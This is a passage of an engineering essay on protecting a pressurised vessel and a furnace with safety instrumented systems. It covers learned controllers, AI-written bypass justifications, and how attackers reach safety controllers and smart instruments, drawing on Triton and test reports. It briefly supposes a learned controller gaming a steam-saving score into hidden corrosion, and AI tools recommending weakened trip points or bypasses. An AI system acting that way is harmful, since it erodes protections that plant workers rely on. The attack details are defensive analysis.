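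Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined timing more closely in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*. A controller works in scans, reading the inputs, running the program and updating the outputs each time. Across eight models and 301 tasks, 84 percent of the programs compiled, but only 72 percent gave the right outputs after every scan. In a sample of 157 failures, checking only the final scan would have missed 98. A momentary error can matter in a SIF because, if the program clears a trip for a single scan, the shutdown valve may reopen without an operator's reset.

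When the models wrote programs directly, 87 percent of the shortest programs passed, compared with 49 percent of the longest. The vessel's SIF program would be among the shortest, and engineers can test nearly everything it does, so they should catch most coding mistakes, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Testing helps much less if an AI tool also chose the trip point, because a program that trips at the wrong pressure passes a test written for that pressure.

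The remaining safeguard is control over loading the program. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) describes a programming assistant, demonstrated on a sorting machine, that cannot load code into the controller until an engineer explicitly confirms it. For a safety controller, someone should also have to turn a key at the cabinet after an independent review, in addition to confirming on a screen.

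### Trip points, test intervals and bypasses

AI tools can also weaken a SIF through advice that seems reasonable. Plant records will contain many trips that cost money and probably no ruptures. A model trained on them can easily produce advice that trip points are too low, tests too frequent and bypasses harmless, because the data lack the accidents that would contradict it.

Raising the vessel's trip point from 100 to 107 bar would prevent some nuisance trips. But the pressure could then peak at 117 bar before the shutdown valve closed, and the relief valve would open at 112 bar. The SIF would still work as specified, but it would no longer keep the pressure below the relief valve's setting.

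A run of passed tests can be too short to justify a longer test interval. If 20 similar SIFs have each passed five yearly tests, they have operated for a combined 100 years without a failure. That supports a failure rate below about 0.03 a year with 95 percent confidence, but the LOPA assumes 0.00876, which would take about 340 failure-free years to demonstrate. If an AI tool recommended testing every three years based on the 100 years, its recommendation would still depend on the original assumption, and the vessel would miss its target at that interval.

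Bypasses also add up quickly. If technicians bypass the SIF for eight hours a month, it is unavailable for 96 hours a year, or 1.1 percent of the time. This raises its PFD from 0.0044 to about 0.015, and the expected rate of ruptures to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ a year unless the plant provides other protection during the bypasses. More than about 49 hours of bypass a year would put the vessel over its risk target.

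An AI assistant that writes a convincing justification for a bypass in seconds removes some of the effort that helps keep bypasses rare. It may also be unable to check the facts behind it. As Taukoor and colleagues point out, a request that mentions a supervisor's approval shows only that someone claims to have it. A better use of AI would be to total the bypass hours and warn when they approach the limit.

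### Operators who rarely run the plant

Before the learned controller at Yokkaichi took over, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, which gave them regular practice. CISA and its partners warn that people who depend on AI can lose the skills to run equipment without it.

The SIF closes the shutdown valve without operators' help, but their skill affects how often it has to. Suppose the vessel's pressure control fails 0.4 times a year, and operators notice three of every four failures early enough to correct them. The SIF then gets the 0.1 demands a year that the LOPA assumed. If the operators lost this ability completely, the SIF would get 0.4 demands a year, and the vessel would rupture about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ times a year. Operators also have to restart the plant after a trip, which may be the first time in years that they control the process by hand.

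A survey published in November 2026 suggests that many practitioners don't know whether their plants could run for long by hand. SANS (2026), which runs the survey every year, asked whether plants could keep their most important processes producing safely by hand for over 48 hours, "without centralized SCADA or DCS control". (SCADA systems supervise equipment spread over a wide area.) In *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, Zorz (2026) reports the results from 696 practitioners: 15 percent said yes, 34 percent said their plants were partially capable, and 40 percent did not know.

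Security leaders were much more confident. In a smaller sample, all of them expected their plants to keep running if attackers took over the office network, and 62 percent expected to run temporarily on manual controls. Yet only 58 percent of the leaders' practice exercises required plant managers and frontline engineers and operators to take part. Among the practitioners, 68 percent said losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create severe operational risk.

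The survey is about cyberattacks and relies on self-assessments, so it doesn't show that learned control has eroded anyone's skills or that plants with more of it do worse. Sustaining production for two days is also much harder than stopping a plant safely. But if 40 percent of practitioners can't say whether their plant could run by hand, a company shouldn't assume that its operators will take over smoothly from a learned controller.

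Practice can prevent some of the loss of operator skill. A plant can schedule shifts in which operators run the process themselves, and it can train them on the simulator used to train the controller. This training should include failures of the learned controller, because an operator who has seen it work well for four years has had no practice in recognising when it is wrong.

### Removing other layers because the SIS is there

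A company can also decide to spend less on protection because a learned controller performs well. If the controller cut the vessel's demands from 0.1 to 0.02 a year, a SIF with a risk reduction factor of 20 would be enough to meet the target, and the company could replace its SIL 2 function with a cheaper SIL 1 one. Later, a new feedstock might make the model less accurate, or the company might switch it off. If demands then returned to 0.1 a year, the vessel would rupture 5 × 10⁻⁵ times a year, five times the tolerable rate.

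IEC 61511 blocks the most direct version of this mistake, which is to justify a weaker safety instrumented function (SIF) by claiming that the controller rarely fails. Analysts may not assume that an ordinary control loop fails dangerously less often than about once in 11 years. This limit may understate the reliability of a very good learned controller, but it keeps the SIF strong enough for times when the controller performs worse.

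The standard is less help against informal reliance. The team that installs a learned controller may accept more ambitious operation because they expect the SIS to catch mistakes. Those responsible for the SIS may agree to postpone a test because the controller has run well for years. Each decision can seem sound if the other layer is assumed not to have changed. To prevent both layers from weakening at once, one person should be responsible for the whole LOPA and review it whenever the controller's limits, the operators' duties or the test schedule change.

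### Damage inside every limit

The SIF does not cover every hazard. The vessel's trip protects against high pressure, but not against gradual thinning of the wall. If the wall has 3 millimetres to spare and corrodes by 0.1 millimetres a year, it lasts 30 years. A learned controller might raise the temperature slightly to save steam. If this tripled the corrosion rate, the wall would last only 10 years, and the vessel could then burst at a pressure below the trip point, even though the temperature and pressure had stayed within their limits throughout.

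The controller would have correctly followed a score that rewarded saving steam but left out corrosion. Frequent changes in temperature or pressure can cause similar damage through metal fatigue, even if the average stays the same. A human operator could make these mistakes too, but a learned controller continuously searches for profitable conditions and may settle in a part of the permitted range that operators used to avoid without knowing exactly why.

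Combinations of readings can also be dangerous when each reading is acceptable on its own, and language models are not yet proven at detecting them. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) tested five models on 60 scenarios with readings from several sensors. The models recognised almost every case in which one sensor exceeded its limit, but gave no precautionary warning when several readings were raised but still below their limits. The models tested included GPT-4o and a small Llama model, so stronger ones may do better, but anyone who wants to use them for this should repeat the test.

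A learned detector trained on the plant's own data might recognise some of these combinations. For slow damage, inspection is usually the better protection, because there are months or years in which to act. Inspectors normally schedule the next visit from past corrosion rates, which may no longer apply once a learned controller changes the temperature. The company should therefore limit the controller to conditions that the inspectors have assessed, and bring the next inspection forward if the controller operates outside them.

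## Which designs keep the barrier working after the control network is lost?

The pressurised vessel's relief valve and its relay trip with a plain pressure switch keep working whatever attackers do over the control network. A separate programmable SIS should also keep working if nothing connects it to that network and nobody carries malware across. An SIS integrated with the BPCS may keep working too, but that depends on passwords, software settings and the position of a key.

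To compare designs, assume that attackers control the BPCS, the operators' screens and every other computer on the control network, including the ones maintenance staff use. They open the vessel's control valve fully while the screens show normal pressure. The operators get no warning, so something else has to stop the feed or release the pressure.

### Five designs for the vessel

| Design | What attackers still have to reach | Cost | What the plant loses |
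|---|---|---|---|
| SIS integrated with the BPCS | The safety program, over a network they already control | Lowest | Little, since operators see all safety data in one place |
| Separate programmable SIS with its own sensors, network and workstation | A forgotten link, or a laptop or memory stick that someone carries across | A second network, workstation and set of screens | The combined record of events, and a single view for operators |
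| The same, with a physical write lock and one-way data export | A way in, and then the lock while it is open | The export device, and a visit to the cabinet for every change | Resets and bypasses from the ordinary screens, and remote support |
| Hardwired trip with a pressure switch | The cabinet or the switch, in person | Wiring, cabinet space and more proof testing | Self-diagnosis, event records and easy changes |
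| Relief valve | The valve or its piping, in person | The valve, discharge piping and flare capacity | The contents it releases, and any quick change of setting |

A plant can combine these designs, and the vessel already has a programmable SIS and a relief valve.

*The impact of safety instrumented system isolation*, by Nidhal Jamal and Uduak Daniels, compares similar arrangements from the user's side. Jamal heads control system support at Petro Rabigh, where the Triton attack took place, and Daniels works on security at Saudi Aramco. They give no prices but expect an integrated system to cost much less, because the supplier provides one set of engineering tools with the connections built in.

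They also list ways full isolation makes daily work harder. Staff still have to take event records and test results out of the SIS and bring updates in, so they use USB drives, which are hard to protect. Operators have to divide their attention between two sets of screens, which matters most when alarms are sounding. Staff may also neglect the security of a system they believe nobody can reach. In Process Engineering's *Open to cyber attack* (2010), Ian Curtis of Siemens warned that people defeat air gaps by moving files on memory sticks.

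With one-way export, the SIS sends readings and events out through hardware that cannot pass anything back, so nobody has to carry a drive to the SIS to collect them. Operators can still see the safety transmitters' readings on their ordinary screens, but they need wired buttons and key switches on a panel to reset a trip or set a bypass. Engineers still have to bring updates in by hand, and the write lock doesn't protect against a corrupted update because the engineer unlocks the controller to install it.

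Relief valves may be less effective when several vessels discharge into one flare system. Attackers who control the whole unit could make many valves open together. If the flare pipework is too small for the combined flow, pressure builds up in it and each valve releases less than its designer intended.

### The suppliers' case for integration

Sergio Diaz, a safety product manager at the supplier Emerson, argues in Control Engineering's *Integrated control system can reduce cybersecurity risk* that separate systems often have more entry points than integrated ones. Besides its link to the control system, a separate SIS may connect to software for managing instruments, storing plant data and keeping safety records, and each connection needs its own protection. In an integrated system, he says, the SIS has one interface, and everything else connects through the BPCS.

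The number of links does matter. If a separate SIS has four links and each independently lets through 5 percent of attackers, about 19 percent would get in through at least one, so a single link that let through 10 percent would be safer. But Diaz's single link starts in the BPCS, and attackers who have taken over the BPCS already control one end of it. His argument therefore applies better to keeping attackers out of the plant than to surviving an attack once they are in.

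Diaz also points out that operators normally set maintenance bypasses from the control system, whether or not it is integrated with the SIS. Attackers could do the same without changing the safety program. He is right that an ordinary separate design doesn't prevent this, but a key switch wired directly to the SIS would, if the logic solver rejected every bypass while the switch was off.

He prefers an integrated system's built-in, proprietary connections to open protocols such as Modbus, which engineers have to configure correctly at both ends. Built-in connections reduce configuration mistakes, but keeping the protocol secret adds little protection, since the Triton attackers used one that Schneider had never published.

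Rockwell Automation goes further and sells a system that runs safety and process control on one platform. It advertises less need for separate engineering teams, which The 61508 Association recommends as a safeguard. Rockwell's Kris Dornan told Control Global (2024) that rules such as IEC 61508 "have relaxed slightly" and made a common system possible. IEC 61511, at least, did not change much on this point, since its 2003 edition already allowed the SIS and BPCS to share equipment under certain conditions.

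### The critics' case

Much like Littlewood and Strigini, De Salis (2021) argues in *CYBER and IEC61511* that the barriers against an accident must differ from one another. He is a process safety engineer at the consultancy DEKRA and helps write the standards on both safety systems and industrial security. He says commercial pressure leads to shared designs because manufacturers can mass-produce one controller for both control and safety, and users can keep fewer spares.

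De Salis gives the example of an accident in Argentina, where one manufacturer had supplied both the control and the safety controllers. Intruders noticed that some controllers had extra software barriers, concluded that the barriers must protect something important, and attacked those controllers too. He gives no date, company or source, so this is weak evidence. The intruders might also have recognised a separate SIS as a valuable target.

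Diversity gives staff more to learn, because two makes of controller have two sets of failure rates, manuals and test procedures. In another of his stories, a safety controller at a British plant failed over a weekend, and an engineer replaced it with another maker's controller that was also certified to SIL 2. A week later a government inspector asked the engineer how he had adjusted the proof test interval for the new model, and he did not know what the inspector meant.

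The two sides agree more than they seem to. Diaz says running the same antivirus software on two separate systems adds work without adding protection, which is close to de Salis's complaint about similar barriers. De Salis names the relief valve and the rupture disc, a thin plate that bursts at a set pressure, as safeguards that a cyberattack cannot reach.

### What the LOGIIC tests found

LOGIIC is a consortium in which oil and gas companies and the US Department of Homeland Security test the security of industrial equipment. One of its early projects compared three ways to connect control and safety systems: on one network, on two networks joined by a gateway, and by a serial cable alone. According to a conference talk that Peterson reported in *ICSJWG*, none of the evaluations impaired the safety function.

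Peterson, a specialist in industrial security, found this "borderline unbelievable". He could not understand why any company would choose the shared network, and would accept the gateway only with a one-way firewall that stopped traffic from the control side. His scepticism seems reasonable, because a test attack can fail for lack of time or the right methods even when a weakness exists. LOGIIC itself cautiously concluded that "greater integration may introduce greater risk."

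*Project 12 Safety Instrumentation Final Report* (Tinnel and Lindqvist, 2021) describes a later project in which tests of safety transmitters, valve positioners and gas and fire detectors from several makers produced clear failures. Most such instruments now communicate by HART, a protocol that adds digital messages to the analogue signal on the same wires. Maintenance staff use it to read diagnostics and change settings from a central computer.

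The testers assumed that an insider had given the attackers administrator access to that maintenance computer. The results therefore apply to a plant that has already lost its network, and don't show how often that happens. From there, the testers changed measuring ranges, alarm settings and valve calibrations, and froze transmitters at a chosen reading. They also often hid the change from the maintenance software. The instruments accepted any valid command because they could not check who had sent it.

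The testers bypassed every password and PIN on the instruments but none of the physical write-protect switches. Only 33 percent of the sampled devices had such a switch. The sample may have been small, since the percentages in the report (22, 33 and 78) would all fit nine devices, so the share in a real plant could be quite different.

The project also compared two ways of connecting the maintenance computer to the instruments. In one, messages passed through the SIS. In the other, the SIS was not on the control network, and messages went through a multiplexer, a device that collects the HART signals from many instruments. The multiplexer gave attackers a route around the SIS to its transmitters and valves, even though this arrangement looks more separate on a drawing. When messages passed through the SIS and its filters were on, the SIS blocked most of the standard commands that would change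 a setting. With the filters off, that arrangement was no better than the multiplexer.

This supports the suppliers' point that a separate SIS can have poorly protected secondary access points. It doesn't show that integration is safer overall, because Project 12 did not look for weaknesses in the safety controllers themselves.

The filters can also block useful diagnostics, because HART doesn't distinguish maker-specific commands that read data from those that change it. An SIS that blocks one kind also blocks the other, and the maintenance computer then loses some of the information that plants buy smart instruments to get. Plants usually leave these commands open. Tinnel and Lindqvist suggest blocking them except when staff are using the maintenance software.

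Encryption stopped other computers on the network from stealing passwords or altering messages, but malware on the maintenance computer could still send commands through the encrypted connection. Zero trust, a security approach in which the sender of every request must be verified, has the same limitation. A gateway can verify senders for instruments that cannot do it themselves, but it will still accept requests from an infected computer that has valid credentials.

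The cheapest remedy is to use the write-protection switches that instruments already have. According to Tinnel and Lindqvist, IEC 61511 requires write protection on all SIS devices. They advise plants to set the physical switch on every instrument that has one and turn off the protection only for maintenance.

### Published flaws in safety controllers

Like Schneider's Triconex, Honeywell's Safety Manager has known flaws. CISA's *Honeywell Safety Manager* (2022) reported that the protocol for programming the controller did not verify who was sending a new program. This affected all versions. The firmware also lacked digital signatures, although an attacker would need access to a serial port to exploit that. CISA knew of no public tool for exploiting these flaws.

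Two Forescout researchers had found the flaws in the Honeywell controller. Forescout's *OT:ICEFALL* lists 56 flaws that come from insecure design choices in industrial products, including that controller and ordinary control systems from several makers. CISA's advisory *Schneider Electric Triconex TriStation and Tricon Communication Module* describes flaws in older Triconex programming software and communication cards. Schneider found and fixed these flaws itself, and CISA gave them the highest severity score, 10 out of 10.

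Security researchers were breaking into safety controllers well before Triton. Curtis mentions that a company put a certified controller into an unsafe state in a live demonstration at a 2008 conference.

These cases weaken the argument for buying the SIS and the BPCS from different makers. Honeywell's and Schneider's controllers both had a programming protocol that did not authenticate its users, so an attacker could use the same method on the second controller, though with new tools. A controller with no published flaws may still be insecure, because researchers may not have examined it.

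Honeywell's main remedy for the protocol flaw was the controller's key switch, which blocks all program downloads when locked. Honeywell also advised customers to restrict access to the programming workstation and limit which computers can communicate with the controller. A physical lock is therefore essential for a programmable SIS on a network.

Software cannot override a key lock that physically disconnects the circuit that writes to memory. If the key only sends a signal that the firmware reads, altered firmware can ignore it, as Triton's hidden code did. Buyers should ask the supplier which kind of lock they are getting.

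### Where a hardwired trip can still be attacked

A relay has no program, but the instrument that feeds it may have settings. Suppose the vessel's hardwired trip uses a smart transmitter with a range of 0 to 150 bar, and the relay acts at two-thirds of full signal, or 100 bar. If someone changes the range to 0 to 200 bar, the relay still acts at two-thirds of full signal, but that is now 133 bar. The relief valve, which opens at 112 bar, would have to protect the vessel alone.

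A mechanical pressure switch can't be reconfigured over a network because a technician sets it with a screw. But it gives no reading, so staff can't compare it with other instruments and may not notice a fault until the next proof test. An older analogue transmitter without digital communication gives a reading and can't be reconfigured over a network either. A smart transmitter is almost as well protected if its write-protect switch is on, but someone has to turn the switch back on after each calibration.

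Many shutdown valves now have a smart positioner, which tests the valve by moving it part of the way. If the solenoid valve sits between the positioner and the actuator, cutting the solenoid's current releases the air from the actuator whatever the positioner does. If the plant uses the positioner to trip the valve, altered settings could keep the valve open. In either arrangement, false test results could make a stuck valve appear to work.

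Anyone who can open the relay cabinet can still defeat a trip with a short piece of wire, and a contractor or a disgruntled employee may have a legitimate reason to be there. But de Salis stresses that a remote attacker takes no physical risk. Someone who has to enter the plant takes that risk, and has to repeat the visit at every other plant they target. Locked cabinets, seals and routine inspections work reasonably well against physical tampering.

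### Logic that does not fit into relays

A pressure trip needs only a few relays, but more complicated functions quickly become impractical. A 2oo3 vote wired in the simplest way uses six contacts, two for each of the three pairs of sensors that can cause a trip. A three-out-of-five vote has ten possible groups of three, so it needs 30 contacts, any of which can weld shut or have a wire come loose.

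Furnaces are harder to protect with relays and timers because the protection system has to carry out a sequence of steps. It must purge the firebox for a set time, check that the fuel valves are closed, light the burners in order and confirm each flame. Engineers built such systems for decades, but every change means rewiring and retesting.

Hardwired copies of every function would also cause many false trips. If a plant added 50, and each tripped falsely once in 20 years, it would have two or three extra shutdowns a year. A company should therefore keep the programmable SIS for the full set of functions and add hardwired trips only for the few hazards that need them.

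### Reviewing the hazard study for attacks

Kenexis developed the security PHA review to find those hazards. A process hazard analysis (PHA), such as a HAZOP, already lists the accidents that could happen in a plant, their causes and the safeguards. According to ISA Interchange, the blog of the International Society of Automation, reviewers then determine whether someone who had taken over the control system could cause each accident.

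The reviewers first check whether an attacker could produce the cause of a scenario. In De Salis's reactor example, an attacker could make the automatic temperature control fail but could not make a worker add the wrong amount of catalyst by hand. If an attacker could produce the cause, the reviewers check each safeguard. They count an on-screen alarm and a programmable safety instrumented function (SIF) as vulnerable, but not a relief valve. The scenario needs further work only if the cause and all the safeguards are vulnerable.

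On the vessel, an attacker can open the control valve, falsify the alarm and perhaps disable the SIF. The relief valve remains, so the scenario passes if the relief valve can release everything that a fully open control valve lets in.

Unlike Cyber LOPA, this review can be done without attack probabilities. De Salis likewise says that SIL against cyberattack can only be assessed qualitatively for now, because there isn't enough data for precise numbers.

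The relief valve still fails in one attack out of 100. Even when it works, attackers who control the BPCS can keep the feed running, so the valve only gains time. Someone has to stop the feed by hand, with a local valve or an emergency stop button that doesn't pass through the logic solver. The review also has the same gaps as the hazard study, including combined upsets that only an attacker is likely to cause.

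If a scenario fails the review, the company can add a safeguard that no attacker can reach over a network. Marszal, in *Security PHA review for analyzing process plant vulnerability to cyberattack*, lists four for a pump that could burst a pipe:

- stronger pipe, able to withstand the highest pressure the pump can develop
- a relief valve that sends the excess back to the inlet or to a safe place
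- a relay that stops the motor when its current is abnormally high or low
- an analogue copy of the SIF, made of an analogue transmitter, a relay that monitors its current, and a solenoid valve

Stronger pipe is the most dependable of these designs because no device has to act. It is easy to specify for a new plant but expensive to retrofit.

The other option is to leave the function programmable and protect it better. Kenexis' *How to Quickly Determine if Safety Functions are Vulnerable* recommends assigning such a function a target security level based on the risk and agreeing on the scale before the first review. Otherwise a team that dislikes the result could lower the target to fit the equipment it already has.

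A rival method, CyberPHA, begins with the computers (Morella, 2019). A team draws up an inventory, looks for weaknesses, divides the system into zones and then holds a workshop on the risks, using consequences from the hazard study. The method can lead to mechanical safeguards as well as security measures, and it should find practical problems that Kenexis's review would miss, such as an unprotected multiplexer. But it takes more work and has to be kept up to date as the network changes, whereas a relief valve that an attacker cannot reach will remain out of reach.

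### A furnace with no mechanical protection

The review is most useful where a relief valve can't help. One example is the fired heater, whose tubes may burst if the flow stops. The hazard study lists loss of flow as the cause and gives two safeguards: a low-flow alarm and a SIF that closes the fuel valve.

An attacker in the basic process control system (BPCS) can start the scenario by closing the feed valve. The alarm appears on screens the attacker controls. The safety instrumented function (SIF) runs in a programmable controller, so the reviewers assume the attacker can disable it. Nothing else prevents a burst tube, so the scenario fails the review.

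The company could add an analogue copy of the SIF. A mechanical flow switch in the feed line would open a relay when the flow fell too low, cutting the current that holds the fuel valve open. This copy wouldn't need to include the furnace's complicated lighting sequence, because operators establish the flow before they light any burner. The programmable SIS would still run that sequence.

The earlier figures for the vessel give an idea of the benefit. If attackers take over the BPCS 0.01 times a year and disable the SIF in 3 cases out of 10, they can burst a tube 0.003 times a year. With a PFD of 0.0077, the value in the IEC guidance for a simple switch, relay and valve, the copy would reduce this to

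0.01 × 0.3 × 0.0077 ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ per year

That is 130 times lower, but still above a target of 10⁻⁵. Ignoring random failures, the furnace would meet the target if no more than about one in eight of the attackers in the BPCS could also disable the SIF, compared with one in 1,000 without the hardwired trip. A plant with a separate network and a locked controller might reasonably expect to achieve one in eight. The plant therefore still needs good security practice, but the hardwired trip makes that practice sufficient.

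The copy can use the same fuel valve as the SIF, since an attacker on the network can't jam a valve that the relay controls directly. But with a shared valve, the copy would add less protection against accidents, because dirt jamming the valve would disable both. A second fuel valve would solve this, but the plant would have to buy and test it.

The low-flow trip also does not prevent a furnace explosion, which can happen if unburnt fuel collects in the firebox and the burners light without a proper purge. That scenario needs its own review, and perhaps a fixed timer that blocks the fuel until the purge is complete.

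### Cyber-informed engineering

Idaho National Laboratory and the US Department of Energy promote a broader approach called cyber-informed engineering. Engineers who follow it consider sabotage while designing the process, when they can still rule out a dangerous outcome by physical means. Security staff usually get involved after the pumps, valves and pipes are in place, when the remaining choices are mostly firewalls and passwords.

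The approach starts with the worst consequences and looks for engineered ways to prevent or limit them. For the vessel, a designer might choose a feed pump that cannot produce enough pressure to burst it. An attacker who opened every valve then couldn't burst the vessel by overfeeding it, but might still do so by heating it. If the process needs a stronger pump, a fixed restriction in the feed pipe could limit the flow to what the relief valve can discharge.

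Suppose the plant normally feeds 12 tonnes an hour, a fully open control valve passes 30, and the relief valve can discharge 20. A restriction that limits the feed to 18 would allow normal operation and keep the worst case within the relief valve's capacity, and it has no software to update. However, the plant could no longer run above 18 tonnes an hour, and a learned controller would have a smaller range in which to search for savings.

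Cyber-informed engineering also covers measures that a safeguard review may miss. Designers should leave out digital features that nobody needs, such as remote configuration of a shutdown valve that technicians visit every year anyway. They should also restrict access to drawings and trip settings, and decide in advance how the plant will run or stop safely when staff no longer trust its computers.

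A company building a new unit can use all of these designs cheaply. An existing refinery can change its pumps and pipes only during a long shutdown, and will have to rely on relays, switches and locks until then.

### Zones and security levels in IEC 62443

IEC 62443, the series of standards on industrial security, divides a plant's systems into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs. Part 3-2, published in 2020, requires companies to put safety-related equipment in zones that are logically or physically separate from other equipment. If they can't separate it, they must treat the whole zone as safety-related.

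The 61508 Association says that a common controller puts the basic process control system and the safety instrumented system (SIS) in one shared zone, while an integrated system with separate controllers can still have a separate safety zone behind a firewall. Siemens' *Managing Your Risk* makes a similar distinction between one-zone and two-zone designs. In a one-zone plant, everything connected to the controller needs the same protection as the SIS. If a learned controller runs there, its server and the route engineers use to load a retrained model need that protection too. Securing equipment that would otherwise have needed less protection could use up much of the money saved on hardware.

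However, the rule accepts logical separation, and a firewall setting may be enough to satisfy it. A plant can therefore comply and still lose its SIS to attackers who take over the firewall. Jamal and Daniels make the same criticism of instructions to "isolate" safety systems, which some companies read as requiring a physical gap and others as requiring a configured network. De Salis warns that zones are not safeguards. They help a company see what an intruder could reach from a given point, but grouping equipment on a diagram doesn't control the pressure in a vessel.

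The series also defines four security levels. Level 1 is meant to protect against accidental or casual misuse, and level 2 against deliberate attacks by simple means. Level 3 is meant to protect against sophisticated attackers with moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems, and level 4 against those with extensive resources and strong motivation. The group behind Triton is probably the kind of attacker level 4 is meant for.

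People easily confuse these security levels with SILs. A security level describes the kind of attacker a system should resist and, unlike a SIL, has no failure probability attached, so an engineer cannot multiply it into a LOPA. For the furnace, it would be sensible to require the supplier and the plant to meet level 4 for the SIS, but an engineer could not use that target to estimate what fraction of attackers would still get through.

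Security measures must also not interfere with protection. IEC 62443 calls functions that maintain safety "essential functions", and its system requirements generally forbid security controls from impairing them. A locked account, for example, must not prevent an emergency shutdown. The vessel's SIF should keep comparing the pressure with the trip point when the firewall fails, a certificate expires or staff unplug the control network during an attack. A company can test this during a planned shutdown by disconnecting the network and raising the signal from the safety transmitters until the shutdown valve closes.
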